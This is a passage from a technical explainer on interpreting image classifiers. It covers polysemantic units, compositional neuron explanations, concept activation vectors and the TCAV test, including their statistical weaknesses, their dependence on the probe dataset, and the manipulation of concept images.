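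The original version of the test compares ImageNet classes, so it requires labels. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for labels by grouping a unit's strongest responses according to which earlier units caused them. It then splits the unit into one subunit per group, with weights that add up to the original. In DINOv2, a newer vision model, splitting units this way raised a score for the similarity of a unit's top images from 36.2 to 64.9 without changing the model's accuracy. Polysemantic units therefore occur in newer networks too. Bağcı and colleagues named the subunits in their examples by hand, and they acknowledge that no available measure fully captures whether a unit represents a single concept.

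Whether concepts count as unrelated also depends on who is judging. The 40 units (31 per cent) that Mu and Andreas called polysemantic are those in which two researchers saw no theme. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information, whether or not people have a description for it. On that definition, some of these units could have a consistent theme that people fail to see.

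### Weaker activations

Both Network Dissection and the original formulas describe only the top 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues divided all the non-zero activations of each unit into five ranges and searched for a three-concept formula for each. They found these results for a ResNet-18 trained on Places:

| Activation range | Average IoU | Units with a "default" formula |
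|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The default formulas combine common colours and general concepts, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of formula for every activation range in untrained networks. These formulas have the highest IoU in the table because weak activations and common colours both cover large areas. A high IoU is therefore evidence of a learned concept only if it exceeds the IoU that an untrained network would give for the same range.

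The middle ranges are more informative. Weaker activations often cover the surroundings of an object, such as buildings or sky, while stronger ones cover the object itself. One unit responds to streets in every range, but in increasingly specific settings. Another unit has formulas for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, so a label based only on its strongest activations would miss most of what it responds to.

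La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 units by hand and called a unit polysemantic unless its formulas for all the activation ranges were related. About 85 per cent were polysemantic by this standard, whereas Mu and Andreas found 31 per cent for the strongest activations. The stricter standard was bound to raise the figure, and La Rosa and colleagues describe the judgement as subjective. Even so, a unit that seems to detect a single concept at its strongest activations is often less selective at weaker ones.

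### Better searches and longer lists

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards everything outside the top few at each step and can't go back. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents a search that always finds the best formula of a given length. For each unfinished formula, the search calculates an upper limit on the IoU that any extension could reach, and drops the formula if another is certain to do better. With three concepts and all of Broden, this took about 1.6 hours per unit for a ResNet-18, roughly as long as the original beam search.

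| Network | Units for which beam search missed the best formula | Average IoU for those units, beam search | Average IoU for those units, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The errors are common but have little effect on IoU. They affect interpretation more, since most of the corrected formulas contain different concepts. In some cases the two formulas have the same IoU but different meanings. For example, beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. Broden has no such pictures, so there is no evidence for this. The optimal search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exception only to flowers.

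Neither search can produce "vertical rails". The guarantee covers only formulas built from listed concepts, and Mu and Andreas warn that a feature missing from the labelled images can't appear in an explanation. They add that the absence of an explanation doesn't prove the network lacks the concept.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, make it easier to extend the list of concepts. The user names any concepts, and a segmentation model that accepts free text outlines them in any set of images. In a test on ADE photographs, using ADE's own concept names, the formulas for the strongest activations had an average IoU of 0.079, compared with 0.070 for formulas based on human outlines. The user can then read the formulas, add a concept that seems to be missing and repeat the search. Someone who suspected that a unit responded to vertical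 rails could test this without outlining rails by hand, if the segmentation model could recognise them. But they would have to think of vertical rails first, probably by looking at the unit's images, as Mu and Andreas did.

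## Concept activation vectors and the TCAV test

A researcher can also use a few dozen photographs of vertical rails to test whether a network has learned about them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes how to turn such photographs into a direction in activation space, called a concept activation vector (CAV). Testing with CAVs (TCAV) then measures whether the network's score for a class, such as "fire escape", responds when the activations change slightly in that direction. The method doesn't require outlining the rails, retraining the network or adding an entry to a list like Broden's.

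### From example images to a direction

The user needs a set of images that show the concept and a set of random images for comparison. The concept images can come from a labelled collection, but a search engine may be enough. Kim and colleagues collected just 30 pictures per concept for one of their tests.

The program runs both sets through the network and records the activations in a chosen layer *l*. For an image *x*, *f*ₗ(*x*) is the list of these activations. The list has one entry for each position in each activation map, so for AlexNet's fifth layer it would have 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 entries.

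The program then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier learns a weight for each activation and a constant *b*, and it assigns an image to the concept if

*w* · *f*ₗ(*x*) + *b* > 0

The points where this sum is exactly zero form the boundary between the two sets. It is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. The list of weights, *w*, is also a vector at right angles to the boundary (its normal), and it points towards the concept images. Dividing it by its length gives the CAV:

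*v* = *w* / ‖*w*‖

This works for any set of images, which is convenient but also a weakness. Thirty concept images and 30 random ones are only 60 points in a space of 43,264 dimensions, and a hyperplane can almost always separate so few points perfectly, whichever way they are grouped. A perfect score on the training images is therefore no evidence that the network has learned the concept, so Kim and colleagues tested the classifier on images they had held out from training.

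They measured this held-out accuracy at each layer and found that it was high for colours throughout the network, but rose in the later layers for objects and people. Network Dissection had found a similar shift from colours to objects, but it found few colour units in late layers. The two results are compatible if late layers still carry information about colour in combinations of units.

Räz points out that, even on new images, the classifier finds only concepts that a hyperplane can separate from everything else. Suppose a concept is present when exactly one of two units is active. The concept images lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the others at (0, 0) and (1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, although a later layer could easily distinguish them.

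*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that the normal can also deviate from the concept's direction. If stripes activate one unit and bright light activates that unit and a second one equally, a classifier can cancel the effect of the light by subtracting the second unit's activation from the first's. This gives the CAV a negative weight on a unit unrelated to stripes. An alternative is to subtract the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, recommend this method when a stable direction matters most. It is also much faster than training a classifier.

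### From a direction to a score

Even if the classifier is accurate, the network may not use the concept. To find out whether it does, Kim and colleagues take an image of class *k* and ask what would happen to the class score if its activations moved slightly along the CAV. Let *h*ₖ be the part of the network that turns the activations in layer *l* into the score for class *k*, before the conversion to a probability. The directional derivative is the rate at which this score changes:

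*S*(*x*) = lim_{ε→0} [*h*ₖ(*f*ₗ(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*ₖ(*f*ₗ(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*ₖ(*f*ₗ(*x*)) · *v*

The gradient, ∇*h*ₖ, lists how quickly the class score rises with each activation. Software for training networks already computes gradients, so the program only has to multiply each entry by the matching entry of the CAV and add the products.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the derivative is positive:

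TCAV score = (number of images in class *k* with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of images in class *k*)

A TCAV score near 1 for stripes and zebras means that a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score for nearly every zebra picture. A score near 0 usually means that the step lowers it, and 0.5 means no consistent effect. However, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) note in *α-TCAV* that a derivative of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one, so a concept that made no difference at all would score 0, which looks like strong opposition.

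The derivative varies between images because the later layers contain ReLUs, and different images activate different units. If only averaging and weighting follow the chosen layer, as in the widened AlexNet that Bau and colleagues built, the gradient is the same for every image, so a single CAV can produce only a score of 0 or 1.

The derivative also differs from ablation because it measures how the zebra score responds to slightly more stripiness in pictures that already contain stripes, not to the removal of the stripes. If the score rose with stripiness and then levelled off, the derivative could be zero for ordinary zebras even though the network would fail to recognize them without stripes.

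### Five zebras in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two units, and the classifier separates striped images from random ones with the weights (3, 4). The length of this vector is 5, so the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Five zebra photographs have the following gradients:

| Image | Gradient of the zebra score | Calculation | Derivative along the CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 | 2.0 |
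| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.3 − 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.3 + 0.4 | 0.1 |
| E | (−3, −4) | −1.8 − 3.2 | −5.0 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. But the average derivative is −0.52, because the large negative value for image E outweighs the other four. If all five derivatives were a thousand times smaller, stripes would barely affect the zebra score, but the TCAV score would still be 0.8.

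The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, not their size. It therefore doesn't measure how much adding the concept increases the probability of a prediction, which is how Kim described it in Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019). The 2017 paper says that one could use the size of the derivatives instead, and *CEBaB* (2022), which compares explanation methods for language models, follows this suggestion by using the raw derivative.

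Counting signs also makes the score unstable. If a different set of random images had given the CAV (0.8, 0.6), about 16 degrees away, the derivative for image D would be −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1. The other four signs would stay the same, but the TCAV score would fall from 0.8 to 0.6.

Wenkmann and Garreau found this problem in real networks, and they warn that a user might get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Using more random images makes the CAV more stable, and its variance falls roughly as 1/*N* for *N* images. But the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling, because derivatives near zero keep changing sign. They therefore recommend averaging the scores from many runs, each with a modest number of random images.

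Schnoor and colleagues prefer to use all the images for one CAV and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. They divide each derivative by its standard error and convert the result to an estimated probability that the derivative is really positive. If the standard error were 0.2 for all five zebras, images A to E would count as 1.00, 0.84, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.00, for a score of 0.64. This treats images B, C and D more sensibly, but it still doesn't measure how strongly the network depends on stripes, since image E would count as 0.00 whether its derivative was −5 or −1.

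### Repeating the test with new random images

Kim and colleagues were aware that even an arbitrary set of images produces a CAV, and they added a significance test to reject meaningless ones. They keep the concept images and train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. A meaningful concept should give similar TCAV scores in every run. A two-sided *t*-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5:

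*t* = (average score − 0.5) / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* is the number of runs. Kim and colleagues also halve the usual *p*-value threshold to correct for testing two hypotheses. All the results they report passed this test.

Statistical significance depends heavily on the number of runs. If the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, 500 runs give *t* = 3.4, which is clearly significant, while 30 runs give *t* = 0.8, which is not. With enough runs, even a score very close to 0.5 can be significant. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses 30 CAVs per concept, and the example in Kim and colleagues' released code runs two random experiments.

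A more serious problem is that the concept images stay the same in every run. A calculation that is not in the paper shows what can happen. It uses 30 unrelated images as the "concept", compares them with 500 random sets of 30, and obtains each CAV by subtracting the random set's average from the concept set's. It also assumes that every image of the class has the same gradient, so each run scores either 0 or 1. A run scores 1 if the 30 chosen images have a higher average along the gradient than the random set.

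The average over all runs is the share of random sets that the chosen images outrank. Since the chosen images are also a random draw, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 runs, any average below about 0.45 or above about 0.55 is significant, so about nine out of ten meaningless concepts would pass the test.

The proportion would differ in a real network, but the cause would be the same. Consistent scores show that the CAV doesn't depend much on the random images, but not that the concept images have anything in common. In slides for a 2018 conference talk, Kim wrote that TCAV gives the importance of a concept "if and only if your network learned about it", which is more than the test can guarantee.

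Held-out accuracy is a useful second check, because a classifier trained on 30 unrelated images should do no better than guessing on other images from the same source. One could also run the whole procedure on many fixed sets of unrelated images and see whether the real concept's average is unusual compared with theirs.

The significance test removed at least one suspicious result, a high zebra score for the concept "dotted" in one layer of GoogLeNet. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" always came out as the most important for zebras.

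### Relative CAVs

Related concepts often have similar CAVs. The CAVs for brown and black hair, for example, may both mostly reflect what distinguishes hair from other things. To isolate the difference, Kim and colleagues replace the random images with images of the related concept. Training the classifier on brown hair against black hair gives a relative CAV, which points from black towards brown. With several related concepts, they combine the alternatives into one comparison set, which for stripes can contain both dotted and meshed textures.

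A relative score can be interpreted only in relation to the comparison set. Swapping two concepts reverses the CAV and the sign of every derivative, so if none is zero, the two scores add up to 1. A score of 0.9 for stripes against dots is therefore the same result as 0.1 for dots against stripes. This result could mean that stripes make a zebra classification more likely, that dots make it less likely, or both. Comparing the concepts with random images would help separate these possibilities.

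### Zebras, fire engines and aprons

Kim and colleagues applied relative TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used networks trained on ImageNet. As one would expect, stripes were important for zebras, red for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

In 2015, Google researchers generated pictures of what a network associated with dumbbells, and the pictures included an arm holding the weight. Kim and colleagues used TCAV to measure this association with only 30 images each of arms and other concepts, such as bolo ties and lamp shades. Arms had the highest score for "dumbbell". The network had apparently learned that an arm is a sign of a dumbbell, probably because the training photographs often showed somebody lifting one.

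The TCAV experiments also included concepts that might reveal social bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a concept for a racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although the networks had no labels for gender or race. Race had a stronger effect in layers closer to the output, whereas textures such as stripes already had an effect in earlier layers.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, interprets the colour scores for fire engines as a sign of geographical bias, because the colour of fire engines varies between countries. That is plausible, but the scores come from photographs labelled "fire engine" and show only that redness raises the class score. A network could use red as one clue and still recognise a yellow fire engine from its ladder. Testing the network on photographs of yellow fire engines would show whether its reliance on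 red causes errors.

A CAV can also represent something other than its name suggests. To check their CAVs, Kim and colleagues ranked images by how closely the images' activations aligned with a CAV. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example photographs of executives showed suits and ties. When they ranked pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three showed women. They presented these rankings as evidence that the CAVs matched their concepts, but pinstripes are only associated with chief executives and are hardly part of the concept. If the CAV for "CEO" had a high score for some class, it would be unclear whether the class depended on executives or on suits.

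As Räz puts it, example images leave the meaning of a concept underdetermined. The photographs of arms probably also contain skin, and perhaps sleeves and gym equipment. A user can reduce the ambiguity by choosing more varied examples, which is an advantage over Broden's fixed labels. However, no finite set of images rules out every other description. The choice of layer and the overlap between concepts also affect the results.

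In an appendix, Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to adversarial images. They altered a picture of random noise until the network classified it as a zebra with 100 per cent confidence, and altered photographs of other things until it did so with 99 per cent confidence. The TCAV scores for these images had a different distribution from those for ordinary zebras. Kim and colleagues suggest recording the usual scores for each class and raising an alert when new images depart from them, though they doubt that this alone would be an adequate defence.

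### Captions as a known answer

Nobody knows how much GoogLeNet relies on stripes, so the TCAV scores for zebras can't show whether the method is accurate. Kim and colleagues therefore built a dataset for which they could estimate a network's reliance on a concept without using TCAV. It contained pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written into the image. A network could learn to classify the pictures using the object, the caption or both.

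Kim and colleagues varied how often the caption was wrong. At a noise level of 0, the caption always named the object. At 0.3, each picture had a 30 per cent chance of carrying a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the correct one. They trained four networks at different noise levels and tested them on pictures without captions. A network that had learned to recognise the objects should still do well, while one that depended on the captions should do badly.

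They then computed a CAV for each object from its pictures and a CAV for its caption from images in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption. For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable.

This is good evidence that TCAV can follow a change in what a network uses. But picture and caption differ from each other far more than most pairs of concepts a user might want to separate, such as executives and suits. The known answer is also only approximate, because a network with high accuracy without captions can recognise cabs from the picture but might still use the caption when one is present.

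Kim and colleagues used the same networks to test saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the class score in a single image. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each person two kinds of map from one of two networks, trained at noise levels of 0 and 1. For each combination of object and map type, participants looked at four images with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

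Their ratings identified the more important one only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. In more than half the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or favoured the wrong one. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

The result is a serious warning about reading saliency maps by eye. It is less useful for comparing the two methods, because nobody asked people to interpret TCAV scores. The researchers interpreted the scores themselves, and they already had a CAV for each of the two possible answers. People might misread TCAV scores too, for instance by taking 0.8 as a measure of how strongly the concept influences the prediction.

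### Diabetic retinopathy

Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease of the retina that can cause blindness. The network grades photographs of the eye from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (most severe), and Kim reports that it was 85 per cent accurate. Doctors assign these grades by looking for particular signs, so the researchers made CAVs for the signs and asked a specialist to review the results.

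For level 4, the scores were high for signs that doctors associate with that level, such as scars from laser treatment, and low for a sign that doctors do not use to diagnose it.

For level 1, the network departed from the doctors' criteria. Microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are typical of this level, had a high score, as expected. But a related category of aneurysms more typical of level 2 also scored fairly high. The network often graded level 1 cases as level 2, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the two findings are connected. The specialist said she would like to tell the network to give the level 2 aneurysms less weight at level 1.

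The connection is plausible, but the score doesn't establish it. A positive derivative for level 1 means that a small step towards the sign raises the level 1 score, which on its own would favour the correct grade. To explain the error, the same step would have to raise the level 2 score by more. Because TCAV ignores size, two high scores could not show which grade gains more. A better test would be the derivative of the difference between the two class scores:

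∇(*h*₂ − *h*₁) · *v*

If the derivative of the level 2 score along the CAV were positive for most of the misgraded photographs, the clinical sign would be pushing them towards level 2. One could then remove the component of the activations along the CAV and see whether the grades became more accurate.

### Concepts that nobody thinks to test

The retinopathy study suits TCAV because doctors already have a list of signs. Kim told Quanta Magazine that a specialist in the disease was excited to be able to test her many hypotheses about the network. Kim considered this an advantage because experts often want to test their own concepts rather than have a program choose them. For example, if doctors noticed that many false alarms had a bluish tint, they could test the concept "blue". The only requirement is that images can show the concept, so "love" would be difficult to test.

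But the doctors would have to notice the tint first. TCAV doesn't show when a user has failed to test a relevant concept, and a network can score high for all the expected signs while depending strongly on something else. With Network Dissection, a unit with no good match can at least prompt someone to look at its images.

Correcting a network with CAVs has the same limitation, because somebody must already know about the unwanted feature and label examples with and without it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a technique for networks that rely on an irrelevant feature, such as a watermark that appears mostly in pictures of one class. The technique computes a CAV for the watermark and replaces each image's value along it with the average for images without a watermark, so later layers can no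 longer use that direction. Delzer and Bender found that the need for such labels was an obstacle to using many correction methods in practice.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit at the start of their paper. They describe interpretation as a mapping from a network's internal values to the concepts people use. They say this mapping "will unavoidably not cover all possible human concepts" and may not explain everything in the network. In their conclusion, they call for ways to "identify concepts automatically". Kim told Quanta Magazine in 2019 that a version of TCAV that discovers concepts was in preparation.

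Kim has since taken a stronger position. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that even a concept they seem to share will turn out to differ on close inspection. They regard classifiers trained on a network's activations, such as CAVs, as tools for communicating concepts that people already know. They propose inventing new words for concepts that people don't yet know.

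A CAV doesn't require a word for its concept. Someone could collect photographs of the corners of rooms, which Broden had no label for, without naming them. The user only has to tell examples from non-examples, but sometimes even that is impossible. Hewitt and colleagues mention a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The program may have recognised some general pattern on the board, but people still don't know what it was, so nobody could have sorted board positions by whether they showed it.

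## How the results change with the example images, the layer and correlated concepts

Network Dissection and TCAV both describe a network using a set of labelled or chosen images, so changing the images may change the description even if the network stays the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on the 365 scene categories of Places. They explained the network once with Broden's images from ADE and once with its images from Pascal.

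### One network, two probe datasets

There were 123 units that passed the usual IoU threshold with both sets of images, and 60 of them had very different labels. (The paper's appendix counts 69.)

| Unit | Best label with ADE (IoU) | Best label with Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
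| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | television (0.086) |

The two labels for unit 9 are nearly synonyms, and a unit that responds to airplanes would also overlap with runways. Unit 239 is more puzzling. It might respond to both pool tables and horses, or to something they share that is on neither list.

To find out whether such units respond to both concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues scored each unit for both of its labels in both datasets. Only 7 of the 69 units had an IoU above 0.04 for both, so they concluded that polysemantic units weren't the explanation. But some of these units may well be polysemantic, because a unit can't score well for a concept that the images hardly contain. Unit 239 has an IoU of zero for "pool table" with Pascal, as one would expect if Pascal has almost no pool tables. Unit 257 has an IoU of zero for "bus" with ADE, probably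 because ADE's label for a bus is "autobus".

The two datasets contain different kinds of images. Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of the ADE images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close-ups of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE's show whole rooms. These differences also affected a simpler method, which predicts the network's answers from the concept labels alone. With Pascal, "dog" was among the most important concepts for predicting cornfields. For hockey arenas, the top concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

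Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training images. To measure the resemblance, they reset the network's final layer and retrained it on each probe dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained network matched 75.7 per cent of those predictions with ADE and 63.7 per cent with Pascal. ADE is therefore the better choice for this network, though still far from a perfect match, and few other image collections have suitable labels.

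### Two directions for one concept

Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained two CAVs, one from each dataset, for each of 32 fairly common concepts. The two CAVs for "rock" had a cosine similarity of −0.024, although both belong to the same layer of the same network and would be expected to point in similar directions. The average over the 32 concepts was about 0.08 (0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table), an angle of 85 degrees. The pairs were therefore only slightly more alike than two random directions in the layer's 512-dimensional space, which typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

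Yet the CAVs separated the concepts well. The average CAV gives a higher value to a random image with the concept than to a random image without it 92 per cent of the time in ADE and 88 per cent in Pascal.

An example with two units shows how two nearly perpendicular directions can both work. Suppose rocks raise the activation of both units by 1. In ADE, other things in the pictures make unit 2 fluctuate ten times as much as unit 1, whereas in Pascal unit 1 fluctuates ten times as much as unit 2. If the fluctuations are independent, the best linear classifier divides each unit's weight by its variance, which is the square of the fluctuation. The weights are then in the ratio 100 to 1 in ADE and 1 to 100 in Pascal:

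cosine = (100 × 1 + 1 × 100) / (100² + 1²) ≈ 0.02

Each classifier relies on whichever unit is more dependable in its own images, and both can recognise rocks accurately. But the TCAV test can give opposite results for the two classifiers. If the gradient of a class score is (1, −0.5), the derivative is about 1.0 along the ADE direction and about −0.5 along the Pascal direction.

Subtracting the average activations of the non-rock images from those of the rock images would give (1, 1) in both datasets. *Navigating Neural Space* calls this a pattern-based CAV and tests it in cases where the true direction is known. The researchers added timestamps to photographs of skin, brightened some X-rays of children's hands, and used computer-drawn birds whose body parts they could swap. They found the true direction by comparing the activations for the same image with and without the concept. The pattern-based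 CAV was closer to this direction than a CAV from a classifier for all three concepts and in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16.

The classifiers were still better at separating images with the concept from those without it. Held-out accuracy, the usual check on a CAV, can therefore show that a layer contains information about a concept, but it is a poor way to tell which of two CAVs points in the right direction.

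Pattern-based CAVs solve only part of the problem, because they ignore variation unrelated to the concept but are still affected by things that tend to appear with it. If rocks appear with mountains in one dataset and with people in the other, the difference between the average activations with and without rocks will partly reflect the mountains or the people. So pattern-based CAVs from ADE and Pascal could still differ considerably.

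A wrong direction matters most when someone uses a CAV to remove an unwanted feature from a network. Using scarce and heavily biased training data, Delzer and Bender compared several correction methods, including two based on CAVs. The most consistently effective method added altered images to the training set and didn't use CAVs.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining a network's prediction of "bathroom" by the toilet and bathtub in the image seems to assume that the network can recognise toilets and bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear classifiers for Broden's concepts on the features of a ResNet-18. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when images containing the concept rank near the top, and adjusted the scores so that rare and common concepts could be compared. The median score was 7.6 per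 cent for Broden's concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes that such concepts are supposed to explain.

The score for bathrooms was 43.3 per cent. The five most important concepts in one explanation of that class scored lower, from 39.9 per cent for "toilet" to 9.6 per cent for "screen door". Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easier to learn than the class.

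That seems too strict, since a network can combine weak evidence. Five independent clues that each made a bathroom five times as likely would together make it about 3,000 times as likely, even if none of them could reliably identify a toilet or a bathtub. The comparison also favours the classes, because the network had trained on many examples of each scene, while some concepts had barely more than ten examples. Still, a concept with a score of a few per cent is a doubtful explanation, because its classifier may have learned little more than the kind of room the object appears in.

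People also have trouble with long lists of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most of them saw an image with a list of concepts and marked the concepts they could find in the image. A program then used their answers to calculate a score for each of four scene classes, and the participants guessed which class the network had chosen. Others saw example images from each class instead of concepts.

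| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct class | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| 10 example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The "correct class" figures for concepts come from the class with the highest calculated score. They hardly change with the number of concepts and are barely better than the figure for example images.

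Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how accurate each was. Eighty-two per cent preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore put the useful limit at about 32 concepts. This limit is based mainly on preference, since no participant had to work with 64 concepts. It applies to how many concepts a person reads at one time, so a program can still search all 1,197 concepts in Broden if it reports only a few.

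### The images that represent everything else

A CAV depends as much on the non-concept images as on the concept images. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, make this explicit by treating the CAV as a random quantity, because different samples of images give different vectors. For a pattern-based CAV, they derive

mean = *μ*_C − *μ*_N

covariance = Σ_C / *n*_C + Σ_N / *n*_N

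Here *μ* is the average activation, Σ describes how the activations vary, and *n* is the number of images. The subscripts C and N refer to the concept and non-concept images. Using more images reduces the CAV's covariance, which makes the CAV more stable. But it stabilizes around *μ*_C − *μ*_N, and *μ*_N depends on which non-concept images the user chose, such as holiday photographs, other textures or random noise.

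The same formulas show that some competing methods are nearly identical. FastCAV, for instance, uses the vector from the average of all the images to the average of the concept images. With equal numbers of concept and non-concept images, this vector points in the same direction as a pattern-based CAV and is half as long.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show that a poor choice of non-concept images can spoil a realistic analysis. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and made CAVs for signs that doctors look for, such as irregular blood vessels. The CAV classifiers were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate when the non-concept images were random skin images. Using images that doctors had labelled as lacking the sign raised accuracy to 60 to 75 per cent.

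However, the new CAVs for opposite signs were often more similar to each other than to any other CAV, probably because both used the same comparison images. The CAV for regular blood vessels had a cosine of 0.11 with the one for irregular blood vessels and zero or less with all the rest. If the average activations for regular, irregular and absent vessels were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two CAVs would run along two of its sides, 60 degrees apart, and have a cosine of 0.5 even if the signs had nothing in common.

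This was hard to see from the TCAV scores. Signs of irregularity had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful scores. Plausible results are weak evidence that a CAV represents its concept, particularly when the user already knows what the answer should be.

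Random variation between runs is easier to deal with. Wenkmann and Garreau base their 1/*N* rule for the variance of CAVs on a theorem about logistic regression, a common type of linear classifier. If the concept images stay fixed and *N* is the number of random images, then under mild conditions

√*N* (*β*_N − *β*_∞) → a normal distribution with mean zero

where *β*_N is the CAV before rescaling and *β*_∞ is the vector it approaches. Experiments with images, text and tables of data confirmed the rule.

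Using more random images often does not stabilise the TCAV score, so the recommendation is to average several runs. If a single run has variance *σ*², the average of *s* independent runs has variance *σ*²/*s*. Suppose the score's standard deviation is 0.1 however many random images go into a run. With 2,000 images, a single run would have a standard deviation of 0.1, but the average of 40 independent runs of 50 images each would have a standard deviation of 0.1/√40, or about 0.016.

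Averaging across runs removes the effect of which random images each run drew, but not the effect of their source, which is the same in every run.

### Deliberately altered examples

A CAV may depend on only a few dozen concept images, so someone who can alter them can change the explanation without changing the network. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) showed that small changes to these images could produce TCAV results suggesting that stripes didn't matter for recognising zebras, or that corgis were important for recognising honeycombs. Images altered to target one network also distorted TCAV results on networks of other designs.

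The effect varied with the class and the layer. Brown and Kvinge also measured the average size of the derivatives instead of the share that were positive, so their figures can't be converted directly into ordinary TCAV scores. But there is a clear practical risk if, for example, a company supplies both a network and the images for auditing it. An auditor would be safer collecting the concept images independently.

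One proposed defence is to include slightly altered concept images when training the CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau describe such a method, by Soni and colleagues, as producing more stable vectors. Schnoor and colleagues examined a more powerful attacker, who can manipulate the CAV itself, and found that this attacker could raise or lower the derivatives for several classes at will. This worst case doesn't show how far an honest choice of images could move the scores.

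### Where the concept appears in the image

The original CAVs have a separate weight for each unit at each position in its activation map. If all the example images have stripes on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues detect this by calculating the length of the CAV at each position:

*S*(*i*, *j*) = √(Σₖ *v*ᵢⱼₖ²)

The sum runs over the units *k* at position (*i*, *j*). Where *S* is close to zero, the gradient has almost no influence on the TCAV score.

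They tested this with Elements, a set of computer-generated pictures they built to study CAVs. Each picture contains several shapes whose colours, textures and positions the researchers control. They also define the classes, so they know which concepts an accurate network must use. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while those for stripes on the right were often not significant. Position dependence can therefore be useful for testing whether the location of a concept affects a network's output.

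A CAV's dependence on location can be an accident of the example images. In the melanoma study, the CAV for dark borders was concentrated at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made the classifier more accurate and made more of the TCAV scores significant, but the CAV remained lopsided. Averaging each activation map before training the classifier would give every position the same weight but discard the information about location.

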